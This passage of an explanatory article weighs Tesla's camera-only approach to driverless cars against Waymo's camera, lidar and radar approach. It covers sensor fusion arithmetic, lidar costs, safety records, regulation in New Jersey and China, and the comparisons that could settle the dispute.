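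The survey supports the idea that attention matters more than eyesight, but it probably understates the effect of darkness. It left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., and its recognition errors might include drivers who looked but failed to see someone in a dark coat. NHTSA also says it did not intend the critical reason to assign blame.

The figures on human crash causes also support every kind of self-driving car equally. A computer doesn't drink, text or get tired, whether or not the car has lidar, and Waymo's cars watch every direction at once, as Tesla's do with eight cameras. The figures don't show how often each kind of car would fail to detect something.

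### When sensors disagree

In August 2025 Musk went further and wrote that lidar and radar make cars less safe because of "sensor contention". He asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" and said this was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Electrek (2025) called the highway claim false, since Waymo was already testing driverless cars with employees on freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

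Musk also wrote that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. In May 2021, the company announced that it would remove radar from Model 3 and Model Y cars built in the United States, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* cites a Washington Post report that several engineers had warned against this. Later software also stopped using the radar in older cars. About two years after the announcement, Tesla began to install a new radar in some vehicles, but FSD still relies on cameras to see the road.

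The problem Musk describes is real, especially with older radars, which could hardly tell a stopped car from a bridge. But when two sensors estimate the same distance, neither has to win. If their estimates are x₁ and x₂, with typical independent errors σ₁ and σ₂, the best combination is:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the camera network estimates that a car is 60 metres ahead, with an error of 6 metres, and radar estimates 52 metres, with an error of 1 metre. The combined estimate is 52.2 metres, with an error slightly smaller than the radar's. If glare has degraded the camera but the software still uses a camera error of 1 metre, the estimate becomes 56 metres, which is worse than using radar alone. The software therefore has to detect when each sensor is unreliable and give it less weight, as Park and colleagues' reliability-weighted network largely did.

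Waymo's software also combines the camera, lidar and radar data before drawing conclusions from any single sensor. Dolgov describes the data as jointly encoded, according to a summary of a podcast interview by Buteau.

It is hard to decide whether a car should brake when one sensor detects an obstacle and another detects an empty road. If each sensor raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles, a car that brakes for either will brake needlessly about twice per 1,000 miles. If it brakes only when both agree, it will miss more real hazards. Keeping only the camera ends the disagreement, but the car then follows the camera even when it is wrong.

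### Measured distances and no backup driver

Lidar and radar also spare the software from having to infer distance. In a single image, a child 1.2 metres tall at 70 metres looks as tall as an adult at 100 metres. Two cameras can estimate distance from the small shift between their images, with an error of about:

distance error = Z² × e / (f × b)

Z is the distance, e is the error in matching the two images, f is the focal length in pixels and b is the gap between the cameras. If two of the imaginary cameras are 30 centimetres apart and the matching error is a quarter of a pixel, the distance error is about 4 metres at 100 metres and about 1 metre at 50 metres.

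Estimating distance by matching detail between images is accurate enough for most braking, but it works badly when there is little detail to match, as on the plain white side of an overturned trailer. A network can estimate the distance from other clues if it recognises the trailer, but lidar can measure it whether or not the network does.

The case for extra sensors is stronger in a driverless car. Tesla's robotaxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals, so no human can make up for what its cameras miss. Lidar and radar could, except when the same cause makes them fail along with the cameras.

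### What another sensor costs

Lidar, which Musk long criticised for its high cost, is now much cheaper. 刘 (2026) reports in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* that Hesai, a large Chinese manufacturer, earned 978 million yuan from lidar in the third quarter of 2026 and shipped 729,700 units. That is about 1,340 yuan each, or $200 at the exchange rate in Hesai's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The average includes lidars for robots as well as cars, but excludes the carmaker's costs for wiring, computing and cleaning.

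Tesla began selling the Cybercab to selected customers in November 2026 for $29,990, plus $299 a month for autonomous driving, according to *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026). An average Hesai lidar would cost less than one month of that subscription.

A full robotaxi system costs much more. newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) puts Waymo's sixth-generation technology at under $20,000 per vehicle, less than half the cost of the previous version. Spread over 250,000 miles, $20,000 is 8 cents a mile. Waymo says radar chips have also become cheaper, but it gives no price for its imaging radar.

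Whether a sensor is worth its price depends on how many deaths and injuries it prevents. At the 2025 death rate, a car that covers 180,000 miles in its lifetime accounts for about 0.002 deaths. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, a $200 lidar would pay for itself if it prevented 0.8% of those deaths, and one that cost $1,000 with installation would have to prevent 3.9%. If the camera-only car had already cut deaths by 70%, the two lidars would have to prevent 2.6% and 13% of the remaining deaths. Counting injuries would lower all four percentages.

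Supporters of cameras can reply that cheap cars sell in larger numbers and so collect more data. Tesla says owners have driven 6.5 billion miles with FSD on, about 30 times Waymo's driverless total. Thirty times the data would cut the reducible error by nearly two thirds if the scaling exponent is 0.3.

But the extra data would not lower the error floor, and Tesla doesn't necessarily train on every mile. Cheap lidar also weakens the argument, because ordinary cars can now collect both camera and lidar data. Hesai shipped 638,100 lidars for driver-assistance systems in one quarter.

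### How much of Waymo's record comes from its sensors?

Waymo cites its safety record as evidence that cameras "aren't enough". Carscoops (2026) reported in August that Waymo had driven 220 million miles with no one at the wheel, compared with 380,000 for Tesla. By September Tesla had reached a million, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one reported injury over that distance, given their rate of about 77 per 100 million miles, so even a million miles without an injury would be weak evidence.

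The companies also differ in more than their sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits detailed maps, which the company says help greatly in poor visibility, and a separate safety program that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo tests its software over tens of billions of simulated miles. It suspends service in some storms, and its staff can advise a car remotely when the software is uncertain what to do. A camera-only car with all these advantages might have a much better record than today's camera-only cars.

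A map and a program that checks the car's path can't fully replace a sensor, because neither can reveal a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected.

Axios reports more direct evidence from Waymo, which found when training its models that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more removed. Axios gives no measurements and says Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate. It also notes that the safety standards Waymo wants others to meet would favour Waymo.

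### Is planning the bigger problem?

Perhaps both sides have missed the main obstacle, since a car can detect everything around it and still misjudge what a cyclist will do or choose a dangerous path. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* counts 58 incidents in NHTSA's investigation of FSD traffic violations and nine crashes in the visibility inquiry, though the two totals aren't directly comparable.

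Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, yet they have driven into floodwater, failed to stop for school buses and come to a halt when traffic signals lost power. More sensors would probably not have prevented most of these incidents. Waymo now uses a vision-language model to help interpret situations that are harder to understand than to detect, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

Better software has also greatly improved perception. According to Buteau, Dolgov said in 2018 that deep neural networks had cut Waymo's pedestrian-detection errors a hundredfold within months. That adds two nines of reliability and supports Elluswamy's view that the information was already in the sensor data. But the gain came early, when misreadings of that data probably far outnumbered hazards the sensors had never recorded, and Waymo's cars already had lidar.

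Planning errors may well outnumber sensing failures today but still not cause most of the deaths. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction usually harms nobody, while one that fails to see a pedestrian on a dark 55 mph road can easily kill them.

### What companies are doing

Waymo has reduced the number of sensors but still uses cameras, lidar and radar. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras (down from 29), four lidars (down from five) and six radars, according to Electrek. The cameras have 17 megapixels. A chip with that many pixels, about 5,000 across, could match the eye's finest detail over roughly 80°. Built-in cleaning systems keep the lenses clear.

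Tesla has expanded its Robotaxi service mainly in Texas and Florida, where it had reached eight cities by 19 November 2026, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. The Cybercab operates only in Austin and Dallas, and the other six cities use the Model Y. A driver still supervises the cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. In July, The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors* reported 42 driverless Teslas on public roads in Texas, where Waymo had authorisation for 577 cars.

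The Cybercab began commercial service in Austin on 3 September. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The document doesn't mention the choice of sensors.

Other carmakers are split, though lidar is gaining. Hesai reported new orders from Cadillac, Geely, Great Wall and a leading European carmaker, and said Wuling will use its lidar in high-volume, mass-market models. Its project with Mercedes-Benz for Level 3 driving is on schedule. XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, has dropped lidar. Volvo also removed it from the EX90 for the 2026 model year, but did so after a dispute with its supplier, Luminar, so the decision is evidence about supply risk rather than about how well cameras work.

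### What lawmakers may require

A New Jersey bill would in effect ban camera-only driverless cars from a three-year pilot programme. Each car would need a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities", in practice lidar and radar according to The Next Web, that could still detect and track obstacles if the cameras failed. LegiScan's *NJ S1677* (2026) shows that the Assembly's version was still in committee in June. A similar New York State Senate bill would define a fully autonomous vehicle as having at least two kinds of sensing.

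Koopman told The Verge that a car needs lidar to drive around the clock on most of New Jersey's public roads today. Tesla wants the state to make the bill technology-neutral and base its policy on outcomes. A camera-only car could then qualify if someone proved that it drove safely enough, but Tesla's million driverless miles are far from enough to prove that.

China has taken an approach closer to what Tesla wants. Its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4*. The draft did not require lidar, according to Global China EV (2026), which debunked a widely shared claim that it did. The standard sets how far ahead a car must detect objects, with longer distances at higher speeds, and requires the car to compensate when conditions get worse, as Gasgoo's *L3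 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* explains. How hard this is for cameras will depend on the tests, because a system that detects a car by day at the required distance may not detect a dark-clothed pedestrian at night.

### What would settle the dispute?

The two sides agree that cameras are necessary and that better software helps. They disagree mostly about facts that the companies could test.

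| Disagreement | Comparison that would help decide it |
|---|---|
| Do cameras capture enough information? | Detection distances for the same objects in darkness and low sun, with one network trained on cameras alone and another on all the sensors |
| Do extra sensors confuse the car? | Crashes and needless braking in identical cars over the same months, with radar randomly on or off |
| Can a larger camera-only fleet make up for missing sensors? | Failure rates by lighting condition for a camera-only system and a multi-sensor one built for the same total cost |
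| Does Waymo's safety come from its sensors? | Waymo's software with and without lidar and radar, using the same maps, speeds, operating limits and remote help |
| Does planning now matter more than sensing? | Replays of serious failures in simulation, with the correct position of every road user given to the planner |

In the first comparison, if Waymo switched off lidar in a network that had been trained to rely on it, the result would understate how well cameras can perform alone. In the last comparison, a crash that still happens when the planner is given every correct position suggests a planning problem, while a crash that no longer happens suggests a perception problem.

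Researchers can't determine by experiment how much safer than a human driver a driverless car should be. Cameras may be enough, even with an error floor, if regulators require only human-level safety, but the same floor could keep camera-only cars off the road if regulators expect them to be ten times safer both at night and by day.
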